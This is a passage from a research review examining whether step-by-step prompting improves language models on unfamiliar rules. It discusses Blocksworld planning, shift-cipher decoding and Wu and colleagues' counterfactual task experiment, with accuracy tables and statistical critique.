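where c depends on the length of each step but not on how many there are. The limit contains no penalty for a new combination as long as every single step is familiar. If the steps themselves differ from those in training, the limit rises by an extra term for each one. Base-9 addition probably belongs to this less favorable case, because 4 + 7 now leads to "write 2, carry 1" and the model has mostly seen "write 1, carry 1".

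The training method also matters. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used string operations similar to those in DataAlchemy. They argue that training on worked solutions alone leaves each operation tied to the contexts where it appeared. When they added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct results, models that had practiced on three operations in a row could solve new combinations and chains of four. Similarly, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a transformer that trained on problems of at most four steps and generalized to problems of up to eleven.

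This kind of training also has limits. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each skill above 69%, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better results for programs that simulate moving objects, where success on unseen combinations of skills rose from almost none to 60–70%. In both studies, accuracy stayed near zero on problems that called for a new kind of solution.

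The DataAlchemy failures show that a model can write perfect solutions to familiar problems without having learned the separate operations, so high accuracy under default rules is weak evidence of a general procedure. The failures do not apply to all written reasoning, however. The later studies suggest that familiarity with the individual steps matters more than familiarity with the whole problem.

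### Planning problems as an early test

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested large commercial models on Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which the solver moves one block at a time to reach a required arrangement. In their simplest version, every block starts on the table and must go into a single stack in a given order, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in turn.

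They used 261 of these problems, with goal stacks of 3 to 20 blocks. The prompts ranged from the general step-by-step instruction to worked examples of exactly this kind of problem. The worked examples in the narrowest prompt showed stacks of two and three blocks. The table gives the percentage of correct plans.

| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
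| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Worked examples with a method for checking any plan | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Worked examples with a method for all Blocksworld problems | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Worked examples of stacking from the table | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

The general step-by-step prompt had almost no effect, producing five more correct plans for GPT-4-Turbo, three more for GPT-4 and one more for Claude. Worked examples helped much more when they were close to the problem, but accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, even though the method stays the same. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns and had not learned the method.

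The figures support this conclusion less clearly than the paper suggests. It states that only the most specific prompt came near the large improvement, but the prompt with a method for all Blocksworld problems did almost as well with GPT-4 and better with Claude. The tiny gain from the general prompt may also have a simpler cause. A plan is an ordered list of steps, so a model that answers "directly" already writes out much of what the prompt would have it write.

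On other tasks in the study, the same instruction raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy from 56.4% to 95.7% on coin flips with up to 28 people, from 10.0% to 52.5% on joining the last letters of up to 20 words, and from 24.1% to 56.1% on long arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers. When the arithmetic prompt also explained that every intermediate result would be a single digit, however, the accuracy of direct answers rose to 45.6%, and the instruction lowered accuracy slightly, to 42.8%.

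Two variants of the letter task resemble tasks with altered rules. One asks for the last vowel of each word, and the other for the first letter of the first word, the second letter of the second, and so on. Stechly and colleagues did not try the general instruction on these variants, but worked solutions raised accuracy from 5.8% to 27.0% on the first and from 1.8% to 26.0% on the second. These gains were substantial, but only about half as large as the gain on the ordinary version, where accuracy rose from 10.0% to 51.1%. Unfamiliarity may not account for the whole difference, because finding the last vowel is harder than finding the last letter.

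To test whether the failures on long problems come simply from small errors that add up, Stechly and colleagues gave five models all 118 single-digit calculations that have a single-digit result. All five got every calculation right, yet the model they tested on long expressions still failed on those. They infer that it had not learned the procedure. But a long expression also requires the model to pick the right part to simplify next and to copy the rest without mistakes, and isolated calculations don't test either skill.

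### Later planning results

Results from newer models have overturned the broader claim that language models cannot plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They also made a second version that replaced every meaningful name with a random string but kept the same rules in the prompt. A model that relies on having seen similar text in training should do much worse on this version.

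| Problems solved, of 360 | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The best conventional planning program solved 234 problems. When the names were changed, GPT-4.1 solved none, as we would expect if the imitation view were right, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer than before.

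Gemini might still have recognized the old problems under their new names. Corrêa and colleagues read its written reasoning and found that it regularly identified four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. It never identified the other four. If recognition explained its success, renaming should have reduced its score far more in the domains it did not recognize, but it solved seven fewer problems in each group.

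Solving problems with random names takes many tokens. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a renamed Blocksworld problem, many more than for an ordinary one. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), four open models without reasoning training, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, solved at most 40% of Blocksworld problems and none in a logistics domain. The largest did slightly better with changed names (35%) than with ordinary ones (30%), a difference of two problems out of 40.

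These results show what models can do, but not what the step-by-step prompt adds. The strongest models in the comparison reason at length without being told to, and Corrêa and colleagues did not test them with reasoning switched off. Changing the names also does not change the rules, so a stored method for stacking blocks would still work once the model had matched the new names to it. The results do refute the claim that written reasoning works only on problems that look familiar.

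### Results that would refute the view

Failure on unfamiliar problems does not by itself show that a model is replaying patterns from training. A model with a general but limited procedure would also fail on very long problems, or on ones where it has to override a habit. The two kinds of model should differ more clearly on unfamiliar problems that are short and easy, like the one-operation problems in DataAlchemy.

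The view would be refuted if the step-by-step prompt raised accuracy about as much under altered rules as under default rules. The model would have to pass the comprehension check and have room to improve on both versions, and the altered rules would have to give different answers from the default ones, as they do in Wu and colleagues' base-9 sums.

Even a smaller gain in base 9 would refute the version in which models copy whole solutions, since a copied base-10 solution gives the wrong answer there. The version in which models use stored methods is harder to refute, because column addition works much the same way in both bases. A stored method could therefore produce some gain even though the sums within each column are unfamiliar. Testing this version would require varying how many of the individual steps are new and checking whether the gain disappears when nearly all of them are.

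Researchers would also have to decide how familiar a rule is before they see the results. Otherwise a defender of the view can explain any success by supposing that the training data contained something similar, as they surely did for base 9. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure this similarity for commercial models, whose training data are secret. A rule invented for the test would make that explanation less plausible.

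## The view that written steps are real but error-prone computation, biased toward the familiar

A third view, between the two above, is that the steps a model writes are real computation, but any of them can go wrong, and the model leans toward familiar rules and likely-looking answers. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, defend this view with a detailed study of one task, decoding shift ciphers. They tested three of the strongest models at the time: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

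### Why a cipher separates difficulty from familiarity

A shift cipher moves every letter forward a fixed number of places in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. Decoding FDW moves each letter back three places, so F becomes C, D becomes A and W becomes T.

The method is the same for all 25 possible shifts, and only the number of places changes. It is also possible to go the short way round, since moving a letter back 25 places is the same as moving it forward one. The fewest places needed for a shift of k is therefore

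min(k, 26 − k),

which rises from 1 to 13 and then falls back to 1. By this measure a shift of 13 is the hardest.

A shift of 13 is also by far the most common online, because forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, counted the shifts in a large collection of web text and found 13 more than 100 times as often as 12. The next most common were 1, which is the natural example for a tutorial, and 3, which Julius Caesar used. In most tasks the familiar problems are also the easy ones, so a high score on them could come from either familiarity or ease. At a shift of 13, however, a model that works out each letter should do badly, while one that relies on memory should do well.

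The cipher also lets the experimenter choose any answer, including nonsense. Prabhakar and colleagues built seven-letter strings, each two tokens long, and had GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, estimate how likely each was. They then sorted the strings into five bins by likelihood. The most likely strings include words such as "mariner" and "shrines", and the least likely include strings such as "xcbrouw". They tested GPT-4 on 100 strings from each bin at each of the 25 shifts, for a total of 12,500 test cases per prompt.

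They compared four prompts:

- The standard prompt describes the cipher, shows that "fgnl" stands for "stay", and asks for the answer to a new word.
- The letter-by-letter prompt also shows how each letter of "fgnl" turns into a letter of "stay", and tells the model to decode one letter at a time.
- A mixed prompt gives every letter's position in the alphabet and has the model subtract the shift from it.
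- The number prompt drops the letters and sets the same subtraction on lists of numbers.

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 got nothing right at most shifts. It averaged 32% with the letter-by-letter prompt and was nearly perfect with the number prompt. Prabhakar and colleagues reason that a model this good at the subtraction would also decode letters almost perfectly if it simply followed the rule, so it must be doing something less systematic. But memory of common ciphers alone can't explain a rise from zero to 32% across so many shifts.

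The number task is a little easier than the letter task because it doesn't require knowing, for example, that T is the twentieth letter. GPT-4 did better with the mixed prompt, which supplies that knowledge, than with the letter-by-letter prompt. But its accuracy was still highest at a shift of 13, so not knowing letter positions explains at most some of its errors.

### How small errors add up

A seven-letter word is right only if every letter is right. If the model decodes each letter correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

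P(whole word correct) = p⁷.

With p = 0.95 this gives about 70% of words correct, and with p = 0.825 about 26%. A drop of 12.5 points in accuracy per letter becomes a drop of 44 points per word. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that errors are independent, and they may not be. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, found that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, often misplaced the letters s and t at a shift of 10. An error like that would recur in words containing those letters and not affect other words.

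Prabhakar and colleagues apply the same idea inside each letter. They suppose that the model moves through the alphabet place by place, without writing the places down, and that each move has some chance of going wrong. If that chance were 1%, the share of correct seven-letter words would be

0.99^(7 × min(k, 26 − k)),

or about 93% at a shift of 1, 75% at 4, 43% at 12, 40% at 13 and 93% again at 25. GPT-4's real accuracy was lower but had roughly this shape, except at 13. It fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered at the highest shifts.

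Familiarity does not easily explain the recovery, since none of the shifts above 20 is common. GPT-4 also differed from the small models trained in DataAlchemy, which failed on unfamiliar problems even when these were shorter than the familiar ones. GPT-4 did better on rare shifts that required less work, as one would expect from a procedure with occasional mistakes.

In some of its mistakes, GPT-4 apparently confused the two directions in which a letter can be shifted. With a shift of 20, for example, the coded letter U decodes to A, which is 20 places back or 6 places forward. GPT-4 sometimes moved 6 places back instead and wrote O. For shifts of 20 to 23, Prabhakar and colleagues found this error often enough to make a second peak in the distribution of letters the model wrote.

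However, the place-by-place moves are inferred from the pattern of accuracy, and nobody has observed the model making them. The model might instead look up whole letter pairs, which could produce a similar curve if it has learned pairs a few places apart better than distant ones.

### How a likely answer wins over the written letters

GPT-4 was much more accurate when the answer was more likely. With the letter-by-letter prompt, its accuracy at a shift of 13 was 26% in the least likely bin and 70% in the most likely bin. At a shift of 4, the figures were 8% and 53%.

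The first two figures happen to match the ones in the calculation above. The difference between them arose when GPT-4 turned the letters into a final answer. At a shift of 13, it wrote all seven letters correctly for 16 out of 100 words in each bin. The table's figures are calculated from the counts that Prabhakar and colleagues give for each set of 100 words.

| Shift and type of word | All letters right | Of these, final answer right | Some letter wrong | Of these, final answer right | Total right |
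|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, likely | 26 | 19 | 74 | 34 | 53 |
| 4, unlikely | 21 | 7 | 79 | 1 | 8 |
| 13, likely | 16 | 15 | 84 | 55 | 70 |
| 13, unlikely | 16 | 7 | 84 | 19 | 26 |

GPT-4 seems to treat the letters it has written as a strong hint about the final answer. If it only joined them, the second and last columns would be equal. After writing S, T, A, Z, for example, it may answer STAY. This corrects many slips in the steps when the right answer is a likely word, but it introduces errors when the right answer is an unlikely string. When all the letters in the steps were correct, GPT-4 still got the final answer wrong for 23 of 37 unlikely strings, compared with 8 of 42 likely words.

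(Prabhakar and colleagues write that final answers were generally less accurate than the joined letters would have been. In three of the four rows here the final answers were more accurate, and by a wide margin for likely words.)

McCoy and colleagues had predicted an effect of this kind from the way language models learn. By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the input, and the second how common that answer is as a piece of text. Only one answer fits a cipher, so the second factor should have no effect when the model is certain of the fit. But if the model is slightly uncertain, it gives other answers some probability, and how common they are affects the result. For example, with invented figures, if the written letters fit STAZ 50 times as well as STAY, but STAY is 1,000 times as common, STAY is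 20 times as probable. The argument describes what a good predictor of text would tend to do when uncertain, whether or not it calculates the two factors separately.

Direct answers are also biased toward the familiar. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences, changed one word in each to something odd but grammatical, and encoded them by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet. When decoding a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 replaced "chanted" with "changed". GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

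*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports what looks like the same mistake in a later model, GPT-4o. Asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, GPT-4o described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second string is right, but the first should be "rakibo". GPT-4o replaced this non-word with an English word that starts with the same two letters. One example proves little, but miscounting seems unlikely to produce "ranker".

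When GPT-4 answered directly, its accuracy was close to zero at most shifts. If that holds at a shift of 4, written steps added about 53 percentage points for likely words and only 8 for unlikely strings, even though the rule, the prompt and the number of letters were identical.

### Familiarity and the spike at 13

With the letter-by-letter prompt, GPT-4's accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, where the number of places to move is greatest, and Claude and Llama followed similar trends. To separate the influences, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct answer while the others stay fixed. They entered five factors for GPT-4:

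1. the likelihood of the coded word
2. the likelihood of the answer
3. how common the shift is in web text
4. the shift k
5. the smaller of k and 26 − k

All but the first had a statistically significant effect (p < 10⁻¹⁵). With thousands of test cases, a p-value this low rules out chance but can come from a small effect. The accuracies above show that likelihood, at least, has a large effect.

The evidence for familiarity is weaker than the p-value suggests because it depends heavily on a single shift, 13. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that the other common shifts, 1 and 3, are also easy. They do not discuss the fact that moving 13 places forward gives the same letter as moving 13 places back. A model that confuses the two directions therefore still gets the right letter with a shift of 13.

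This may account for some of the spike, but probably not for most of it. If it did, the written letters should have been unusually accurate at a shift of 13, but they were right less often than at a shift of 4. Even for unlikely strings, GPT-4 wrote wrong letters but still gave the right answer 19 times at 13, compared with once at 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at 13 the model can get the answer either from its written letters or directly from the coded word by memory, and can use the second method to correct the first.

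Results for direct answers at shifts other than 13 also support the role of familiarity. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the first version of the study by McCoy and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences at a shift of 1 and 76% at a shift of 3, but 2% at a shift of 2. Difficulty cannot explain the low score, because a shift of 2 lies between the other two.

### Whether the content of the steps matters

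Although 55 likely words came out right after wrong letters, GPT-4 still needed to write the letters down. Prabhakar and colleagues had it go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In one version they also told it to think of the correct letter without writing it. Accuracy fell to about the level of the standard prompt both times. Even a partly wrong set of letters was evidently useful, because six correct letters out of seven are usually enough to identify a common word.

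The content of the worked example mattered much less. GPT-4 did about as well as with a correct example when the example's decoded letters were random, and when the example demonstrated a shift of 14 but the prompt described a shift of 13. The prompt still described the rule correctly, so GPT-4 did not need to learn it from the example, which seems to have served mainly to show the layout of one letter per line.

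This makes it more plausible that the findings extend to a prompt with no worked example. If the example contributes only a layout, a general instruction that leads the model to produce a similar layout should have a similar effect. But the study didn't test whether "Let's think step by step" leads the model to produce one.

### From a worked example to a general instruction

*Embers of Autoregression* contains the nearest direct test, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on whole sentences. The prompt showed one coded phrase with its solution but no intermediate steps, and added "Make sure to think step by step". This wording, in the middle of the prompt, had worked better in an informal trial than "Let's think step by step" at the end.

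Asking for written steps raised decoding accuracy substantially, but the same biases remained. Accuracy still spiked at a shift of 13 and was higher at 1 and 3 than at 2, and the model still decoded likely sentences correctly more often than unlikely ones. For encoding, where the model turns an ordinary sentence into cipher text, asking for written steps appeared to lower accuracy. This fits the idea that the model is biased toward likely text, because the correct output is always a very unlikely string. However, GPT-4 encoded only 21% of ordinary sentences correctly when it answered directly, so accuracy had little room to fall.

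Chen and colleagues later ran a true zero-shot version. They gave 18 models a short description of the task and a general step-by-step prompt, with no solved example, and used 25 words from the likeliest bin at each shift. The spread between models is enormous:

| Model | Correct with the step-by-step prompt, % |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 30.4 |
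| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 44.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 93.6 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 98.4 |

Compounding may exaggerate the differences. Under the p⁷ formula, 0.8% of words corresponds to about 50% of letters and 79.5% to about 97%. A model can therefore have a fair grasp of the cipher and gain almost nothing from written steps, as long as the evaluator counts only whole words. (The formula ignores the repair of likely words, so the true letter accuracies may be lower.)

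Chen and colleagues did not collect direct answers, so their scores don't show how much written steps improved accuracy. They did compare the general prompt with more specific instructions, which each model wrote for itself after seeing three sample questions. The specific instructions raised the largest Llama model from 44.2% to 61.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 30.4% to 57.6%, but GPT-4o mini fell from 77.4% to 66.6%. The improvements tended to be larger at uncommon shifts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the specific instructions reminded the models how to wrap around the end of the alphabet. If so, part of the disadvantage of an unfamiliar rule comes from a poorly laid-out procedure, which better instructions can fix.

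### The same biases in a reasoning model

OpenAI's o1 was among the first models trained to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version, o1-preview, on the sentences from their previous study. Its accuracy on the shift cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. GPT-4's accuracy when answering directly, at a shift of 13, had ranged from 13% to 51%. Long reasoning raised accuracy across the range but did not narrow the gap between likely and unlikely sentences.

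Familiarity of the rule mattered much less for o1 than before. On likely sentences, o1 did about equally well at shifts of 12 and 13. It also formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. McCoy and colleagues suspected that these tests were too easy to reveal a difference, and made some of them harder. With less likely sentences, o1 did better at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 12. When all the words in a list began with the same letter, it did better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

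OpenAI hides o1's reasoning but reports its length, which follows a similar pattern. o1 used far more tokens at a shift of 12 than at 13, even where its accuracy was the same, and it also used more for unlikely answers. On three of the five pairs of common and rare tasks, however, the lengths were almost identical, so an unfamiliar rule doesn't always lead to longer reasoning.

In the test by Chen and colleagues, o3-mini scored 98.4% on likely seven-letter words, leaving too few errors to reveal much about bias. They did not test the unlikely strings on which o1's predecessors had failed. This evidence therefore doesn't settle whether newer reasoning models have lost the preference for likely answers or would still show it on harder problems.

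### What the view predicts when the rules change

A shift of 13 is the closest thing a cipher has to a default, though it is less of a default than base 10 is in addition. The rare shifts therefore resemble altered rules. On these, GPT-4 got almost no answers right when it answered directly, but a fair number right with written steps. Written steps should not have helped without the familiar rule if the model could only repeat solutions. But the gain also varied between shifts, whereas one might expect a uniform gain if the model had a general ability to follow any rule it understands.

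The view therefore predicts that altered rules will differ among themselves, for reasons one can partly specify in advance:

- The more steps the altered task takes, and the less reliable each one is, the smaller the gain.
- A rule that is unusual but still turns up now and then in the training text should allow a larger gain than one that almost never does. (Wu and colleagues also consider how common their altered rules are.)
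- If the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, the gain should be smaller, and it can be negative if the model overrides correct steps at the end.

On this view, models should do fairly well at base-9 addition, because the procedure is short and a number such as 72 is no more unusual as text than 71. They should do worse on a logic problem whose correct conclusion contradicts common sense, because the likely answer differs from the correct one.

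Familiarity also makes direct answers more accurate, which leaves less room for written steps to improve accuracy under the default rule. Without written steps, GPT-4 decoded about half of ordinary sentences at a shift of 13 and almost none at a shift of 2. Written steps could therefore improve accuracy more under the altered rule and still be consistent with this view, even though the model remains less accurate there.

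As with the imitation view, researchers testing this view have to estimate how familiar a rule is before they run the model. They also need to know the number of steps and how likely the answers are. Prabhakar and colleagues could measure all three for the cipher. It would count against the view if models that understood a rare rule gained nothing from written steps on short problems with ordinary-looking answers, or if accuracy well below 100% stayed the same as problems of the same kind grew longer.

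## Whether the gain carries over to altered rules: the eleven-task experiment

The 2023 experiment by Wu and colleagues tests all three explanations. It covered four commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. All four are now obsolete, so the results describe how the prompt worked on models of that time. Wu and colleagues' 2024 conference paper has the same figures.

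With the prompt, GPT-4 was less accurate under altered rules than under familiar ones in every task. But the gain from the prompt was larger under altered rules in seven of eleven comparisons and smaller in four.

### The tasks and their altered rules

Wu and colleagues tested eleven tasks, but they ran the program-writing task only without the step-by-step prompt. The other ten tasks still give eleven sets of results to compare, because the researchers count guitar and ukulele chords as one task but report them separately.

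| Task | Default rule | Altered rule | Questions per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 | 1,000 |
| Program execution | Lists numbered from 0 | Lists numbered from 1 | 113 |
| Syntax: find the main verb and its subject | English word order | Five other orders | 100 |
| Logic: decide whether a conclusion follows | Premises fit common sense | Premises contradict it | 81 |
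| Spatial: give the coordinates of objects in a room | Usual directions | Two swaps, three rotations, one random order | 100 |
| Drawing: write code that draws an object | Upright | Upside down, or turned by 90° or 180° | 100 |
| Guitar: find the finger positions for a chord | Standard tuning | Five other tunings | 120 |
| Ukulele: the same | Standard tuning | Four other tunings | 108 |
| Melody: name the nth note of a famous song | C major | 20 other keys | 56 default, 1,120 altered |
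| Chess: decide whether a short opening is legal | Usual starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 400 |
| SET: find the card that completes a set | Usual rule | Opposite rule for the number | 100 |

SET is a card game in which each card has a color, a shape, a shading and a number. Three cards form a valid set if, for each attribute, they are all the same or all different. Under the altered rule, two cards must share a number and the third must have a different one. The prompt gives the model a board of twelve cards and two of the three cards in the set, and the model must find the third.

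In several tasks, a model that ignores the altered rule cannot score well. Half of the chess openings are legal only from the usual starting position and half only from the altered one, so guessing gets 50% right. For program execution, Wu and colleagues started with 969 test cases and kept the 113 whose output depends on how lists are numbered.

The comprehension checks differ by task. For the guitar, the model names the notes the strings produce at a given fret. For SET, it judges whether three cards form a valid set. For drawing, it adds a line at the top of the picture, and the line has to turn with the object.

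Without the prompt, GPT-4 scored 74% on the SET check and 55% on the check for drawings turned by 90°. With the prompt, it scored 96% and 87% on these, and at least 87% on every other check. Better understanding of the rule may therefore account for part of the gain on SET. On the 90° drawings themselves, however, accuracy fell from 59% to 47% with the prompt. The weaker models often failed the checks. GPT-3.5 passed 26% of those on list numbering, and PaLM-2 gave the altered starting squares in chess correctly 23% of the time. Their low scores on those tasks may come partly from not understanding the rule.

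### GPT-4's gains under both sets of rules

Every score comes from a sample of questions, so some of the differences between scores are due to chance. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a score of 50% on 100 questions, this is 5 percentage points. A gain is a difference between two scores, and its error combines theirs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the relation, which for the step-by-step score S and the direct score D is

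SE(S − D) = √(SE_S² + SE_D² − 2r × SE_S × SE_D).

Here r is the correlation between the model's results on the same questions with the two prompts. If each score has an error of 5 points, the difference between them has an error of about 7 points when r is zero and 5 points when r is 0.5. The correlation is usually positive, because a question that is hard with one prompt tends to be hard with the other. Since r can't be calculated from the published totals, the errors below are calculated with r set to zero, which probably makes them somewhat too large.

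The next table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent, averaged over the altered versions of each task, and the gain in points with one standard error. The drawing scores are human ratings.

| Task | Default: direct → prompt | Default gain | Altered: direct → prompt | Altered-rule gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100.0 → 98.2 | −1.8 ± 0.4 | 51.8 → 57.3 | +5.6 ± 1.0 |
| Program execution | 58.4 → 73.5 | +15.1 ± 6.2 | 18.6 → 24.8 | +6.2 ± 5.5 |
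| Syntax | 88.0 → 76.0 | −12.0 ± 5.4 | 65.6 → 68.6 | +3.0 ± 3.0 |
| Logic | 93.8 → 98.8 | +5.0 ± 2.9 | 74.1 → 82.7 | +8.6 ± 6.4 |
| Spatial | 79.0 → 98.0 | +19.0 ± 4.3 | 30.3 → 25.5 | −4.8 ± 2.4 |
| Drawing | 82.0 → 86.0 | +4.0 ± 5.2 | 56.3 → 50.0 | −6.3 ± 4.1 |
| Guitar | 47.5 → 42.5 | −5.0 ± 6.4 | 12.3 → 17.3 | +5.0 ± 2.0 |
| Ukulele | 39.8 → 20.4 | −19.4 ± 6.1 | 1.9 → 10.2 | +8.3 ± 1.6 |
| Melody | 48.2 → 64.3 | +16.1 ± 9.3 | 20.4 → 44.9 | +24.5 ± 1.9 |
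| Chess | 73.8 → 87.8 | +14.0 ± 2.7 | 50.0 → 53.6 | +3.6 ± 3.5 |
| SET | 100.0 → 100.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 → 61.0 | +40.0 ± 6.4 |

As a rough rule, a change in accuracy should be at least twice its standard error to be taken seriously. By that standard, under default rules the prompt raised accuracy in program execution, spatial reasoning and chess, and lowered it in addition, syntax and ukulele chords. Under altered rules, it raised accuracy in addition, melody, SET and both instruments, and lowered it in spatial reasoning by just enough to meet the standard. If the prompt had no effect, about one of the 22 changes would still meet it by chance.

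The altered-rule gain is larger in seven rows, but in some of them the difference is too small to show which gain is really larger. For program execution, the gains differ by 8.9 points, with an error of about 8. The difference is at least twice its error in only six rows. The altered-rule gain is larger in four of these (addition, syntax, ukulele and SET), and the default gain is larger in the other two (spatial reasoning and chess).

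In three of those four tasks, the prompt lowered accuracy under the default rule, and in SET the default score was already 100%. None of the four shows the prompt clearly helping under both rules and helping more under the altered one. Melody comes closest, but its gain under the default rule was only nine more correct notes out of 56.

The results for spatial reasoning and chess are hard to explain if the prompt draws out a general ability to reason. With the prompt, GPT-4 stated the altered directions and starting squares correctly every time, so it had understood the rules. But the prompt improved accuracy on these tasks only under the default rules. In chess, GPT-4's judgments under the altered rule were hardly better than guessing.

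The SET and melody results count just as much against the view that the prompt only gets the model to repeat familiar solutions. With the prompt, GPT-4 answered 40 more of 100 SET questions correctly under a rule that Wu and colleagues made up by reversing part of the usual one. A stored solution for the usual game would often give the wrong card, though GPT-4 may still have used a stored method, such as comparing cards attribute by attribute.

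The standard errors in the table are probably too small for some tasks. The 1,120 altered melody questions come from only eight songs, and a model that fails on a song in one key will tend to fail on it in the others. The altered tunings also reuse the same chords. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends calculating standard errors by group in such cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes the usual conversion of standard errors into confidence intervals as safe above about 100 questions, but there are only 56 default melody questions.

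### What the averages hide

On addition problems, GPT-4 gained an average of 5.6 points across the four altered bases, but no base had a gain close to that average. Accuracy rose by 18.1 points in base 11, 15.2 in base 9 and 11.0 in base 16, but fell by 22.1 in base 8, from 82.3% to 60.2%. With 1,000 sums per base, the error of each change is only about 2 points, so chance cannot explain the differences between bases.

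The spatial task is similar. The prompt raised accuracy from 57% to 71% when Wu and colleagues swapped north and south, but lowered it from 34% to 13% when they assigned the four directions at random. Guessing would get about 17% right, because all three objects in a room have to be in the right place.

In the drawing task, the loss came almost entirely from objects that have a right way up, such as a house. For these, accuracy under the altered rules fell by about 12 points on average, and by 29 points for rotations of 90°. It fell by less than one point for objects without a right way up. These objects hardly test the altered rule, because something like a ball looks the same upside down.

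The result for drawing also depends on how the pictures are judged. Wu and colleagues used an image-recognition model, CLIP, to sort the same drawings into the 100 kinds of object. With CLIP's labels, the prompt lowered default accuracy by 5 points and raised altered accuracy by 1 point, each the reverse of the direction found with human ratings. Wu and colleagues warn that CLIP may overlook orientation, which makes the human ratings more trustworthy here, but neither set of changes is large enough to rule out chance.

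In the melody task, the gain under altered rules varied with the note's position in the song. It was between 32 and 39 points for the second, third, fifth and sixth notes, 7 points for the first, and 2.5 points for the seventh.

### The other three models

The same prompt helped the weaker models much less. Each cell gives the gain under the default rules, then the gain under the altered rules. PaLM-2 has no results for programs or drawings because it could not produce long enough outputs.

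| Task | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1.3 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | −1.0 / +1.6 | −1.1 / −12.2 | −16.5 / −8.0 |
| Program execution | +14.2 / +0.9 | +0.9 / −7.1 | – |
| Syntax | −22.0 / −3.8 | −4.0 / +0.4 | −5.0 / −0.6 |
| Logic | −13.6 / −1.2 | +13.5 / +1.3 | +4.9 / +7.4 |
| Spatial | −5.0 / +7.2 | −1.0 / −3.2 | −6.0 / −4.0 |
| Drawing | +15.0 / −5.3 | −8.0 / +5.3 | – |
| Guitar | 0.0 / −1.2 | +5.0 / +3.3 | 0.0 / +0.3 |
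| Ukulele | −8.3 / 0.0 | +6.5 / +1.2 | +0.9 / +0.7 |
| Melody | +26.7 / +4.4 | −1.8 / +2.9 | −9.0 / −0.2 |
| Chess | +0.1 / −5.5 | +1.0 / +0.4 | +0.5 / −0.3 |
| SET | −36.0 / +3.0 | +9.0 / +14.0 | +7.0 / −4.0 |

Some of the largest losses are in base 16. Claude's accuracy there fell from 32.4% to 6.6% and PaLM-2's from 23.4% to 1.2%. PaLM-2 had passed 93.5% of the comprehension checks for that base, so the failure seems to lie in carrying out the sums. (Why writing out steps can make a model worse is a question of its own, taken up in the next section.)

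Wu and colleagues write that the prompt helps in most cases. This is fair for GPT-4, whose accuracy rose with the prompt in 15 of 22 cases. For the other three models, accuracy rose in 30 of 62 cases, and many of those increases are too small to be meaningful.

### Common rules, nearby rules and longer numbers

Wu and colleagues chose the bases partly to separate how common a rule is from how close it is to the default. Bases 9 and 11 are next to 10 but rare, whereas programmers often use 8 and 16. How common a base was turned out to matter more than how close it was to 10. When GPT-4 answered directly, it got 82.3% right in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, but 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11.

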